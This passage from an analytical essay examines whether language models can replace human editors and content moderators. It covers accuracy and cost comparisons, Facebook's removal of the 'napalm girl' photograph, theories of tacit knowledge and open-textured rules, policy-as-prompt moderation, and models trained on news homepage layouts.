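Platforms' own tests, such as Meta's, don't show how the platforms scored the human reviewers. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed comparison, *AI vs. Human Moderators*. They work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos. Professional reviewers and six models judged 1,500 videos for three categories of content: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content.

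The table shows the results for the people and three of the models. Recall is the share of risky videos that a reviewer caught, and F1 combines precision and recall into a single score with a maximum of 1.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
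| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

The people cost about 65 cents a video, and the cheapest model in the table cost about 2 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught slightly more of the risky videos than the people did, but its precision and recall imply that it also wrongly flagged roughly 23 percent of the safe ones, compared with 2 or 3 percent for the people.

More than half of the videos in this test were risky, and those false alarms would matter more if risky videos were rarer. If only one video in a hundred were risky, Gemini 2.0 Flash would wrongly flag about 23 safe videos for each risky one it caught, compared with two or three for the human reviewers.

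The human reviewers' score may be too high, because it was based on a senior colleague at the company checking a sample of their reviews. If the whole team shared a misunderstanding, the resulting errors would be counted as correct. The models also avoided some human mistakes. One reviewer marked a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as free of death and injury, while every model classified it correctly. But all the models mislabelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

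Newer models are better at some interpretive tasks. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) found that the best cheap models matched 97 to 99 percent of a benchmark's labels for posts about research, including sarcastic ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much earlier model, had matched about 80 percent of the labels on the main part of the test.

Costs have also fallen. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a commercial moderation model that charges about four cents per million tokens, or several hundred thousand words. It was about as accurate as all but the strongest of 14 leading models. But *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, failed to flag nearly a fifth of harmful content.

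### Hate speech on a real platform

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of rule-breaking posts than real platforms. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided this by sampling 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own rules. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

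Only about 0.29 percent of the tweets were hateful, so a filter that wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the others would flag more than three innocent tweets for every hateful one it caught. Every system that Tonneau and colleagues tested either missed much of the hate or flagged many innocent tweets, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate only at very low precision. The older classifiers often confused hate with ordinary rudeness, or with tweets that quoted hateful remarks. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better, but hateful tweets will still be a tiny share of what they screen.

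Moderation at Twitter was also poor before Elon Musk bought the company and cut its staff. Five months after the sample day, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets, while scams were far more likely to have disappeared. Musk took over during those five months, but the old moderation team was still in place for about the first month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. Replacing this arrangement with mediocre software would not have made moderation much worse.

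The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding whether each one was hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score, so human reviewers could concentrate on those. In a simulation of this approach, as many moderators as Twitter reported having in 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80 percent of exposure to hate in English would have cost about $66 million, or about 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue. The simulation favors the reviewers by counting a hateful tweet as dealt with once it reaches them, but it raises the cost estimate by assuming that three people are paid to check each tweet.

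### The harm of moderation work

Moderation can also harm the people who do it, which measures of accuracy and cost don't capture. Levi and colleagues mention documented damage to reviewers' well-being and cite a 2023 study of moderators by Ruth Spence and others. That study was qualitative, so it can't establish how many moderators are harmed.

Levi and colleagues left extremely graphic videos out of their published dataset, so their figures are little evidence of how well software handles the videos that people have most reason not to watch.

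Using software to rank posts for human review could make the reviewers' work more distressing. The moderators in Tonneau and colleagues' simulation check 100 tweets an hour, all chosen because they are likely to be hateful, and each tweet goes to three people instead of one. The researchers warned their own annotators about the material and let them withdraw at any time, but someone who depends on a moderator's wage may find it harder to quit.

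Software can spare people the most distress when a moderator needs to judge a video of abuse only once and a program can then find the copies, as Facebook's did. Accepting a few more errors with such material is reasonable if fewer people have to watch it. That argument is weaker for sarcasm or disputed political posts, which are hard to judge but much less distressing to read.

### How much of the loss remains?

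A machine's apparent error rate should be compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. Suppose a model contradicts an experienced moderator on 12 percent of posts, and a second moderator contradicts the first on 10 percent. The model then disagrees with the first moderator only two percentage points more often than the second moderator does. Its disagreements might still be worse, for example if they all affected one group of users.

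This greatly reduces the apparent loss of oversight in borderline cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked people which of two models had made the better moderation decision. Their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale like the one used for the tweets. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, people preferred the same decision in only 40 percent of cases. So nobody can say with confidence that software gets such cases wrong, or that a human moderator would have got them right.

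The failures at Facebook and MSN are much harder to excuse by the same comparison. Editors would not have split evenly over whether to call a dead man "useless" in a headline, or whether to invite readers to guess how a young woman had died. People also seem most dependable in clear cases like these. The NeurIPS reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones, and Tonneau and colleagues found the most agreement on extreme hate speech.

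Human error therefore accounts for much of the apparent loss in close decisions, but very little of it in obvious mistakes. On the German homepage, software that arranged approved articles for regular readers increased clicks. No study has measured how common each kind of case is on a whole platform, so the loss can't be reduced to a single percentage. People can stop an obvious mistake only if they see it, and most hateful posts on Twitter stayed up even while the company still had its moderators.

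## Which judgments went missing with the people?

An editor may stop a bad story by applying a written rule, spending a few minutes reading, or using tacit judgment. Only the tacit judgment is necessarily lost when the editor leaves, because a company can give written rules to software or a new employee and can pay someone else to read. Several of the failures at Facebook and MSN involved rules that the companies had dropped or checks that nobody had time to make, so the companies could have avoided them without the original staff.

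| What people did | Case that shows it | What the judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checked that a claim was plausible and that others confirmed it | Trending's false story about Megyn Kelly | An explicit rule, which Facebook dropped |
| Recognised who or what a picture showed | MSN's photograph of the wrong Little Mix singer | Time and attention |
| Saw that two acceptable items were offensive side by side | MSN's poll beside the report of Lilie James's death | Mostly tacit judgment |
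| Told importance from popularity | Trending's story about alien life | Tacit judgment, helped by an explicit rule that Facebook dropped |
| Made an exception when a rule defeated its purpose | Facebook's removal of the "napalm girl" photograph | Tacit judgment, and permission to use it |
| Noticed a new kind of case and told the people who write the rules | Meta's staff in 2026, who struggled to reach anyone about difficult cases | Tacit judgment to notice it, then time and a contact to report it |
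| Held an item back and answered for the choice | MSN's obituary calling a dead man "useless" | Time, attention and a named person |

### Checking claims and recognising people

An editor checks a claim by looking for other things that would have to be true if the claim were. This would have exposed Grok's false report of a missile strike on Tel Aviv. An editor also checks whether the sources are independent or merely copy one another. By the time of the Kelly story, Facebook required its reviewers only to count the sources.

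Suspicion, the sense that a claim is odd enough to check, is tacit, so it is hard to capture in written rules. But editors who have to check every item, as Facebook's curators did, rely on it much less.

Recognising a face is also a tacit skill, but comparing two names would have been enough to catch the Little Mix error. The slang behind Grok's story about a basketball player vandalising houses with bricks was harder to recognise. A glossary could include one such word, but nobody can list jokes that haven't been made yet.

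### Judging what belongs together and what matters

The offence came from combining a poll with the Guardian's report on Lilie James's death. The report itself was fine, and polls are harmless on most pages. A site with 1,000 articles and 50 polls can form 50,000 pairs, far too many to write a rule for each. A general rule against polls on deaths would have stopped this one, but not the food bank entry in MSN's guide to Ottawa. An editor can catch both by imagining how the page will look to its readers, including a dead woman's family. Most people can do this quickly, though few could say in general which pairs they would object to.

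Software can count popularity, but importance is a judgment about what readers ought to know, even if few of them click. For *Negotiated Autonomy*, Peterson-Salahuddin and Diakopoulos interviewed 18 American journalists and editors about how social media algorithms influenced their choices. The journalists considered what they thought the algorithms favoured, but weighed it against their own sense of newsworthiness and their independence. Editors who work this way use popularity as evidence and can overrule it. As with Mr. Gates, though, what they say in interviews may not match what they do.

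Facebook once had a written substitute for this judgment, a rule that made a topic "major" if ten chosen outlets were leading with it. Software could easily have applied the rule, but it worked only because editors at those outlets still used their tacit judgment to decide what to lead with. Facebook later dropped the rule.

### The "napalm girl" photograph

In September 2016, two weeks after dismissing its Trending editors, Facebook got into a dispute over a decision that people had made.

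The photograph dates from 8 June 1972, when South Vietnamese planes mistakenly dropped napalm on their own troops and on civilians near Trang Bang. It shows children running down a road, with nine-year-old Kim Phuc at the centre, naked and screaming from her burns. The picture won a Pulitzer Prize for Nick Ut of the Associated Press. The agency still credits him, but World Press Photo, which runs a photography contest, now has too much doubt to do so, as it explains in *Authorship attribution suspended for The Terror of War*.

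In *How the Picture Reached the World*, Faas and Fulton recount that on the day the picture was taken, an editor in the agency's Saigon bureau rejected it for frontal nudity, which the agency did not allow at any age. Staff were still arguing when Horst Faas, who ran the bureau's photo department, returned from an assignment and pressed the New York office by telex to make an exception. Hal Buell, the photo editor there, agreed that the news value outweighed the nudity, and they compromised by sending no close-up of the girl alone. Faas is describing a decision that reflects well on him, but World Press Photo's *The Terror of War* also records that editors at the agency disagreed about the nudity before deciding to publish.

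In 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland included the photograph in a Facebook post about seven pictures that had changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed it. Espen Egil Hansen, editor-in-chief of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, described what followed in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, which the Ethical Journalism Network republished (Hansen (2016), in *#DearMark*). Egeland posted Kim Phuc's criticism of the ban, and Facebook barred him from posting. Aftenposten put the picture on its Facebook page. On 7 September Facebook's Hamburg office emailed the newspaper to demand its removal. Facebook deleted the picture less than 24 hours later, before Hansen had replied.

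Hansen printed his letter on Friday's front page. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photograph the same day, and Facebook removed her post within hours, according to The Local's *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo* (2016). The company first defended the removal, saying it was "difficult to create a distinction" between one photograph of a nude child and another. It then reversed its decision, citing the picture's history and global importance.

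One person flagged the post and another deleted it, according to Texas Public Radio's *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016). Toh's Reuters investigation, *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (2016), also attributes the first removal to a front-line monitor. Both reports drew on conversations with people at the company. Hansen, however, complained of "algorithms encoded in your office in California", and Müller-Helle's *Napalm Girl as Data Set* also describes the deletion as automatic.

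That monitor may have recognised the picture. Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove. The trainers taught that it broke the rules despite its historical significance, because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without consent. Facebook also trained front-line staff to use as little discretion as possible. Only two months earlier, its head of policy, Monika Bickert, had told NPR that people must stay in charge of moderation because software could not understand context, yet in this case Facebook had instructed its moderators to ignore the context.

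The trainers' reason had some merit. *The Napalm Girl Standard* draws on a 2022 article in which Kim Phuc recalled growing up "detesting" the photograph and asking why nobody had protected her. Yet she had also objected to Facebook's ban. A rule against nude pictures of children exists to protect them, and deleting a 44-year-old news photograph over its subject's objection did little to protect her. To judge such a case, a moderator needs to know what the rule is for, notice that applying it would not serve that purpose, and weigh what would be lost by deleting the photograph. The agency's compromise in 1972, which was to show the event but spare the girl a close-up, was subtler than either option open to a moderator, who could only choose "keep" or "remove".

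A moderator also needs permission to act on such a conclusion. The Saigon editor had applied his rule as strictly as Facebook's monitor did, but his colleagues could reach someone who could overrule it. According to Toh, a removal at Facebook went to regional managers if it drew more complaints, and could reach a small group of senior executives if the controversy continued. Users could not formally appeal the removal of a single post. The executives eventually made an exception after a newspaper and a prime minister intervened, but few people whose posts are wrongly deleted can get that kind of help.

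Six weeks later Facebook promised to allow more newsworthy material that broke its rules. Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) conceded in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* that newsworthiness was "highly subjective". The company still uses such exceptions sparingly, and Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* reports 44 in the year to June 2025. Despite its promise, Facebook made a similar mistake in 2018, when it deleted and then restored a post about the Holocaust with a photograph of starving, undressed children in a concentration camp. Since November 2020 its rules have allowed some pictures of child nudity in the context of war crimes or famine if a news agency posts them. Read literally, this exception would cover a post by the Associated Press but not one by Egeland or Solberg.

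### Telling the people who write the rules

When a post fits no existing rule, a moderator has to notice this, resist forcing the post into the nearest category, and tell somebody who can change the rules. *Practicing Moderation*, a study of community moderators, describes this sort of work using Schön's idea of the reflective practitioner, who adjusts when something surprising happens and later thinks over what to do differently. Schön contrasted this with applying established techniques to problems that somebody has already defined.

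For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2023), Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 members of a moderation team at a chat platform they call FanBase. In late 2020, false claims about the American election were spreading in some of the platform's right-wing chat rooms. The moderators debated for an hour or two whether to act against individual users or whole rooms. Adrian Williams (a pseudonym) argued that the mostly left-leaning team was being too lenient to avoid looking biased. The team also considered whether its politics made the subject too emotional. They reached no firm conclusion and, as Williams recalled, warned some of the users. But the discussion became the company's first attempt at a misinformation policy, and new staff took part alongside experienced ones.

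FanBase's moderators also routinely asked each other for second opinions, and they needed a colleague's agreement before deleting a very large room. Another moderator, Amir Bahar, remembered when ten of them could sit in a circle for 10 or 20 minutes and reach an understanding without writing anything down. This no longer worked well once the team had grown to about 40, and the company set up a formal policy team. If the company had replaced those early moderators, any rule that existed only in their conversations would have been lost.

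FanBase was an unusual employer. Its moderators handled about 500 reports a week and earned an average of $90,000 a year, according to the head of policy. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) describes the typical outsourced moderator as reviewing hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each. The FanBase interviews are also self-reports, and ten of the 19 people had worked there for seven months or less.

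Facebook's contractors had much less chance to report anything. They told The New York Times in 2018 that they had no mechanism for alerting the company to holes in its rules, according to NDTV's *Facebook's Leaked Content Moderation Documents Reveal Serious Problems*. In BuzzFeed News' *Newly Leaked Facebook Documents Show How The Company Sets Up Its Moderators*, a moderator said much the same about cases that the written policy did not cover. Facebook staff discussed the rules over breakfast every other Tuesday in California, according to The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From Facebook's Leaked Moderation Documents*. Because so few reports of new cases could get through, Facebook would have lost few of them by replacing those contractors with software, while FanBase would have lost a great deal by replacing its team.

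Moderators may also need to talk to each other before they can settle a difficult case. In a study of posts about Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, annotators met to discuss their disagreements, and the rate of disagreement then dropped to 40 percent. Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* reports that 51 percent of the labels chosen by majority vote would have differed from those the annotators agreed on in discussion. Some annotators also thought the rules, which were based on X's policy, did not cover dehumanising words that had recently come into use. The agreed labels were not necessarily accurate, since one persuasive annotator sometimes won over the rest. Still, separate votes from several people or models would have missed whatever the discussion added.

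### Holding an item back and answering for it

Editors often hold back a story they expect to publish later, as Mr. Gates did when he waited for a newer version. They have to weigh the disadvantage of publishing late against the chance that an hour's delay will bring a correction. That takes some experience, and also permission to leave a space empty or give it to another story.

McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed the moderators of reader comments at The New York Times about roughly the first 24 hours after a story breaks. The moderators were trying to protect the newspaper's credibility as well as manage the discussion, so they were concerned with more than whether a comment broke a rule.

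Answering for a choice is a duty more than a skill. Hansen wrote that the media must consider publication "in every single case", and he signed his name to his refusal to delete the photograph. He complained that the reply he could expect from Facebook was a brief, formal reference to universal rules. Newspapers also fall short of his ideal, and Mr. Gates's reasons were not always consistent, but his employer knew whom to ask. After MSN published the "useless" obituary, outsiders could not find out whether anyone had approved it. A company can fix this by naming a person with the time to look at the material and the authority to refuse it, even if it recovers none of the lost expertise.

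### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who knows that a story was false can name the check that would have caught it. Almost any failure will fit at least one of the seven kinds of judgment, and the list leaves out the cases where software did well. The list could look convincing even if editors would have made the same mistakes.

Some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. Facebook had written down its sourcing rules before the Kelly story, and the FanBase moderators were describing ordinary work. The judgment about which items should appear side by side has the weakest support, because the evidence for it comes almost entirely from MSN's failures. No study here shows editors routinely preventing such pairings, although it would be surprising if they never did.

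The failures may have causes other than the loss of human reviewers. Blackwell, who held workshops with 33 moderation professionals, blames them partly on companies' chronic underinvestment in safety and the pressure to operate worldwide. A company that spends too little may dismiss staff, loosen its rules and accept poor articles at the same time. The staff cuts would then be only one result of underinvestment, and rehiring people without giving them time or authority would achieve little. The napalm girl case fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the list.

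Several findings would count against the list. If experienced editors with the same time and instructions stopped no more of these errors than untrained people, we would have little reason to credit them with tacit skill. If sites that had kept their editors ran wrong photographs and cruel pairings as often as MSN, the cause would probably be the speed or volume of publishing. The categories would be in doubt if two people separately sorted a new set of failures and often put the same failure in different rows.

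## Can editorial judgment be written down or learned from examples?

A company that wants software to make an editor's tacit judgments can have people write down what editors do, or it can train the software on choices editors have already made. Written instructions now work for much routine moderation. Training on past choices captures some preferences that instructions miss, although its results on news are still modest. Both methods are weakest on cases nobody has seen before.

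### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face from thousands, but they usually can't explain how. Polanyi thought they rely on the details of the face while attending to the whole. If they concentrate on the details, they may lose the whole, as a pianist may stumble when thinking about each finger. A written list of features would leave out how the person puts them together. The economist David Autor later called this "Polanyi's paradox" and treated it as an obstacle to automation, because people can't program a task by hand unless they can state the procedure.

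People may be unable to say what they know for different reasons. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is what people pick up only by living in a society, such as how to deal with other road users in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins calls the relational kind the key to separating the three, presumably because it covers everything left unstated only for lack of time or interest.

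Newsrooms have plenty of relational tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Nobody taught Danish journalists to value exclusivity, but Schultz watched them for three months and worked out that they did. A machine can use a criterion like that as soon as someone writes it down.

Editors need little bodily skill, and Collins thinks a machine could in principle acquire that too. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), he reasons that physics can fully explain cycling, but riders can't calculate fast enough to use the equations. The paper itself rejects any explanation based on quantity and argues that some knowledge can't be written down at any length. On either view, someone drafting a rulebook by hand will fail, but if the problem is only one of quantity, faster computers would eventually overcome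 it.

Most of an editor's sense of taste is collective. What counts as a cruel joke changes from year to year, and people keep up by talking to each other. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter, which nobody can do by following a fixed procedure. Similarly, an editor who perfectly reproduced yesterday's front page would have failed.

Collins holds that no algorithm can capture collective knowledge. According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), he once argued on these grounds that computers would never drive cars to their destinations in traffic. Driverless taxis now do so in several cities. A machine can evidently perform some social tasks well enough without living as people do, though this doesn't prove that the cars have social knowledge. Collins's division is therefore more useful for judging what people can write down than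 for judging what machines can do.

### Rules with unclear edges

Even if an editor could state everything they knew, the resulting rules would still leave some cases undecided, for a reason the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. It clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and thought every general rule has it.

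This is partly because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts. Hart also pointed out that their aim is unsettled until an unforeseen case comes up. When they banned vehicles from the park, they never had to decide whether peace there mattered more than a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Somebody now has to choose between the two, and that choice makes the aim more definite.

Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, objected that purpose matters even when the wording seems clear. He imagined local patriots mounting a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but few people would want the rule to forbid the memorial. The "napalm girl" photograph, which plainly broke Facebook's rule on child nudity, was a similar case.

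Longer rulebooks may not make people more consistent either. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Reviewing each other's work made the inspectors more consistent, but adding rules did not.

### Writing a rule about polls and deaths

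MSN's poll on how Lilie James died suggests an obvious rule that no reader poll should appear beside a report of a death. The table shows three attempts to improve this rule.

| Version | What it gets right | What it still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No reader poll beside a report of a death | Blocks the MSN poll | Blocks a poll on a late singer's best song; allows one on where a missing child might be |
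| 2. No poll asking how someone died, disappeared or came to harm, or who was to blame | Allows the song poll; blocks the one on the missing child | Blocks a poll on whether the government was to blame for deaths in a flood; allows "Did he deserve it?" |
| 3. Version 2, with a ban on judging the victim and an exception for public policy | Allows the flood poll; blocks "Did he deserve it?" | Allows "Should schools hire guards?" hours after a killing at a school; allows a poll on party drinks beside a fatal drink-driving crash |
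| 4. No poll that would hurt the bereaved or make light of a death | Covers every case above, if the person applying it judges well | Does not settle which polls would do this |

Even the plain words in version 1 are hard to apply. If an article about a company mentions its founder's death in the twelfth paragraph, it is unclear whether the article counts as "a report of a death". The word "beside" is also unclear on a phone, where a poll can only appear above or below an article.

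The second and third versions are improvements, but each new clause brings new cases that it handles badly. A publisher could add a one-week waiting period after a death, and then find a flippant poll beside a report of the inquest a year later. The fourth version avoids this by describing the harm itself, but whoever applies it must still make the judgment that the rule was supposed to replace. A program that matches words or topics can't make that judgment, so amending the rule stops helping at this point.

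A publisher might sensibly go back to version 1, because readers lose almost nothing when a crude rule blocks a harmless poll about a singer. Microsoft chose an even cruder rule when it disabled polls on all news articles. Crude rules work less well when the blocked items matter, as Facebook found with its rule on child nudity.

Language models have changed what a company can do with the fourth version. Their training text includes a lot of writing about grief, tact and bad taste, so they can apply an instruction about hurting the bereaved, well or badly, while older software couldn't apply it at all.

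### Policies as instructions

In August 2023, OpenAI proposed using its GPT-4 model to help clarify content moderation policies. Policy experts would write a policy and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 would label the same examples using only the written policy. Where the labels differed, the experts would prompt the model to explain its labels, clarify the wording and try again. OpenAI said this could cut the time needed to introduce a new policy from months to hours. In its tests, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones.

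This procedure resembles the amendments to the poll rule, in that the model's mistakes show where the wording is unclear. It can reveal a gap only if one of the chosen examples falls into it.

Researchers now call the method "policy-as-prompt". *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes two forms. In the simpler one, the model receives the policy and the item to judge, and in the other it also receives examples of items that do and do not break the policy. In both, a platform can change its rules by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

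*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the calculation. The system joins a task instruction *I*, the policy *P* and the content *C* into one input. The model then estimates

*p* = Pr(violation | *I*, *P*, *C*)

and the platform treats the item as a violation if *p* is above a threshold *τ*. The policy does not determine that threshold. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 would catch more violations and wrongly remove more innocent posts, the same choice that YouTube faced in 2020. Two platforms with identical written rules could therefore enforce them very differently.

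A model can also draft the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system called Deep Policy Research, which writes a structured moderation policy for other models to apply. On an OpenAI benchmark covering five kinds of harmful content, two small models moderated better with these policies than with a bare definition or a few examples. The paper also tested the system on advertisements with images. In several areas, though not all, the drafts were about as good as sections written by experts.

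This suggests that much of a typical moderation policy is relational knowledge, which a system can gather because people have already stated it somewhere. But the benchmark's labels reflect distinctions people had already drawn, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a system can write a policy for a new kind of abuse, where nobody has yet decided what to forbid.

Some researchers doubt that better policies and models will be enough. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out that a platform's policy is only one layer of instructions. The model's developer has usually set instructions that take priority, and users can hide their own in a post. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, an open model from 2025, applies a policy supplied by the developer using it and explains its decisions, but the policy still works only if the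 model follows it.

Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment. Better models may overcome many of the technical faults, but the point about communities is harder to answer. Volunteer moderators learn what their rules mean by applying them, and revise them when they fit badly. FanBase's first misinformation policy, for instance, came out of an argument among moderators about a real case. If a model applies all the rules, Neumann and colleagues expect the volunteers to lose that knowledge and start wording their guidelines for the model instead of for each other. This could happen even if the model made no mistakes.

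### Scoring news by written criteria

Editorial criteria are harder to test than moderation rules because editors may not agree on how to apply them. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, tried to measure how much editors agree for a news exchange among its members. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) describes how 27 experienced editors scored 30 articles on four criteria: depth of analysis, relevance across borders, diversity, and looking forward.

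The reliability of the editors' average scores ranged from 0.94 for depth to 0.75 for looking forward, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures are high because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. If 15 editors contributed to each average, the figures would imply a reliability of about 0.52 for a single editor judging depth, and only 0.16 for one judging whether an article looked forward. One editor's scores for diversity averaged 0.18, while another's averaged 3.2. A panel like this can supply a fairly steady standard, but newsrooms don't have 15 people score every story.

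Mel and Noir kept the definitions short for the editors, who were expected to fill in the rest from experience, but had to lengthen them and add examples for the models. In effect, they were writing down some of the editors' relational knowledge. The best two of the eight models then chose four of the editors' top five articles. The paper gives this figure as 75 percent, although four out of five is 80 percent. Picking five articles at random would have matched fewer than one on average, so the models had clearly captured something. But three of the eight matched only two, and a test based on five articles can't rank the models reliably. All eight models are also old now.

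In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) gave a model the narrower task of finding story leads about the use of AI in newsrooms. They prompted it to score each lead from 1 to 5, considering timeliness, impact, controversy and general interest. Three of the researchers scored 75 leads themselves and agreed with each other only weakly, with kappa values between 0.03 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

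Five OpenAI models matched the researchers' average score exactly for 14 to 46 percent of the leads, and came within one point for 72 to 92 percent. Coming within one point is a loose test, because a program that always answered 3 would pass it for every score from 2 to 4. By one standard measure, all five models did worse than a program that gave every lead the researchers' overall average.

Hagar and colleagues then ran the best all-round model on live news for a week, and a working reporter on their team checked a sample of 20 leads. The reporter and the model gave the same score 27 percent of the time. The reporter agreed with half of the model's high ratings, and three of those leads were new to the reporter, a useful result for a system that cost about 15 cents per daily run.

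The model tended to overrate vague descriptions of clever technology and underrate tools that had already changed how a newsroom worked. The reporter wanted to know who was using a tool, where and since when. None of the prompt's four news values expressed that preference, but it is easy to state once someone has noticed the mistakes, and the next version of the prompt could include it. Some unwritten editorial judgment can be written down in this way, once an editor has seen a model's mistakes.

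### Learning from front pages

News sites publish their editors' choices throughout the day, so software can learn from those choices without anyone explaining them. The largest collection is NewsHomepages, for which volunteers saved the homepages of 3,489 news sites twice a day, gathering 363,340 snapshots between 2019 and 2024. In *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences* (2025), Spangher, Vu and colleagues used the snapshots to train models of what editors consider important.

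Their software first had to find the box that each article occupies on the page. A method based on the page's code worked well on tidy pages but got only 61 percent of the boxes right on the most difficult pages. The researchers used the method's best results to train an image-recognition model, which got 90 percent right on those same pages.

They then compared articles in pairs. An article's position means little by itself, because a minor story can lead the page on a quiet day. But if an editor gives one article more space or a higher place than another on the same page, the editor probably thought it more important. The researchers paired neighbouring articles, removed dates and authors' names, and trained a small language model to predict from the remaining text which one the editor had favoured. This method partly accounts for Galtung and Ruge's balance factor, because it compares each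 story with another from the same page, though not with the whole page.

Three professional journalists, one of them formerly at The New York Times, judged 100 pairs of the newspaper's articles to check whether layout reflects importance. They agreed moderately well (kappa 0.6). The table shows the best model's F1 scores against the newspaper's layout and against the journalists' choices.

| What counted as favouring an article | Predicting the layout | Matching the journalists |
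|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Position only | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Size and position | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The model was best at predicting size, but size was a poor guide to what journalists thought important, so the 0.93 score does not show that software had nearly mastered the editor's job. A high score for reproducing a record is weak evidence that a model has learned editorial judgment unless someone has checked that the record contains that judgment.

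Results for 13 other outlets ranged from 57 to 82 percent accuracy. Some of those figures also overstate how well the model performed. For the technology site Ars Technica, accuracy was 65 percent but F1 was only 0.18.

Spangher, Vu and colleagues list several further limits. They tested only American sites, and their method does not cover journalistic ethics, instructions from management or traffic figures, all of which can affect a page. Comparing pairs also simplifies decisions editors make about the whole page. Like most records of editing, homepages leave out the stories that editors rejected.

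The models may not transfer well to other material. The researchers had them rank policies from San Francisco's city government, and 81 percent of about 100 journalists said they were impressed and would consider using such a system. Their reaction doesn't show that the models found the right leads, and the researchers admit some of the choices seemed random. They also had models of different outlets rank the same articles, and report that the models of right-leaning Fox News and left-leaning Mother Jones agreed unusually well. In an earlier version of the work, *NewsHomepages* by Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025), the surprising match was between Mother Jones and Breitbart. *NewsHomepages* acknowledges that nobody knows how one outlet's editors would rank another's stories, so neither match deserves much weight.

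### Explaining a choice and predicting it

The 2026 study by Spangher, Huang and colleagues more directly compares written criteria with learning from examples. It covers 42 tasks in seven fields, including journalism. For each task, the researchers built three models of the same human decisions. The simplest used only checks that a program can run, such as measuring length. The second added criteria stated in words, which a language model scored. The third also learned from the texts and decisions, so it could pick up preferences that nobody had stated.

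The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher score to an item that people had chosen than to one they had not. Guessing would be right half the time, for a result of 0.5. If the full model reaches 0.70 and the stated criteria alone reach 0.67, the criteria account for 0.17 of the 0.20 gain over guessing, or 85 percent. The researchers estimated this share at 85 percent or more for journalism and about 61 percent for acceptance decisions in academic peer review.

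That share is measured against what the full model could predict, which may be a small part of what editors know. It is therefore only limited encouragement for anyone writing instructions for an automated editor. On homepages, the model scored only 0.63 and the stated criteria about 0.57. An early version had scored 0.99. Removing clues such as the outlet's name barely lowered that score, but balancing the topics cut it to about 0.75. That made the test stricter than a newsroom would need, since editors have good reason to put a disaster story above a recipe.

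Human annotators could explain between 69 and 90 percent of the homepage placements using news values such as impact and conflict. Spangher, Huang and colleagues take this to mean that people can put the judgment into words and that the study's models fall short. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the annotators were explaining placements that editors had already made, and the same news values might have explained the opposite placements just as well. A story about a bus strike could lead the homepage because the strike affects everyone in the city, or sit lower because the story was in yesterday's paper. A fairer test would hide the placement and ask the annotators to predict it.

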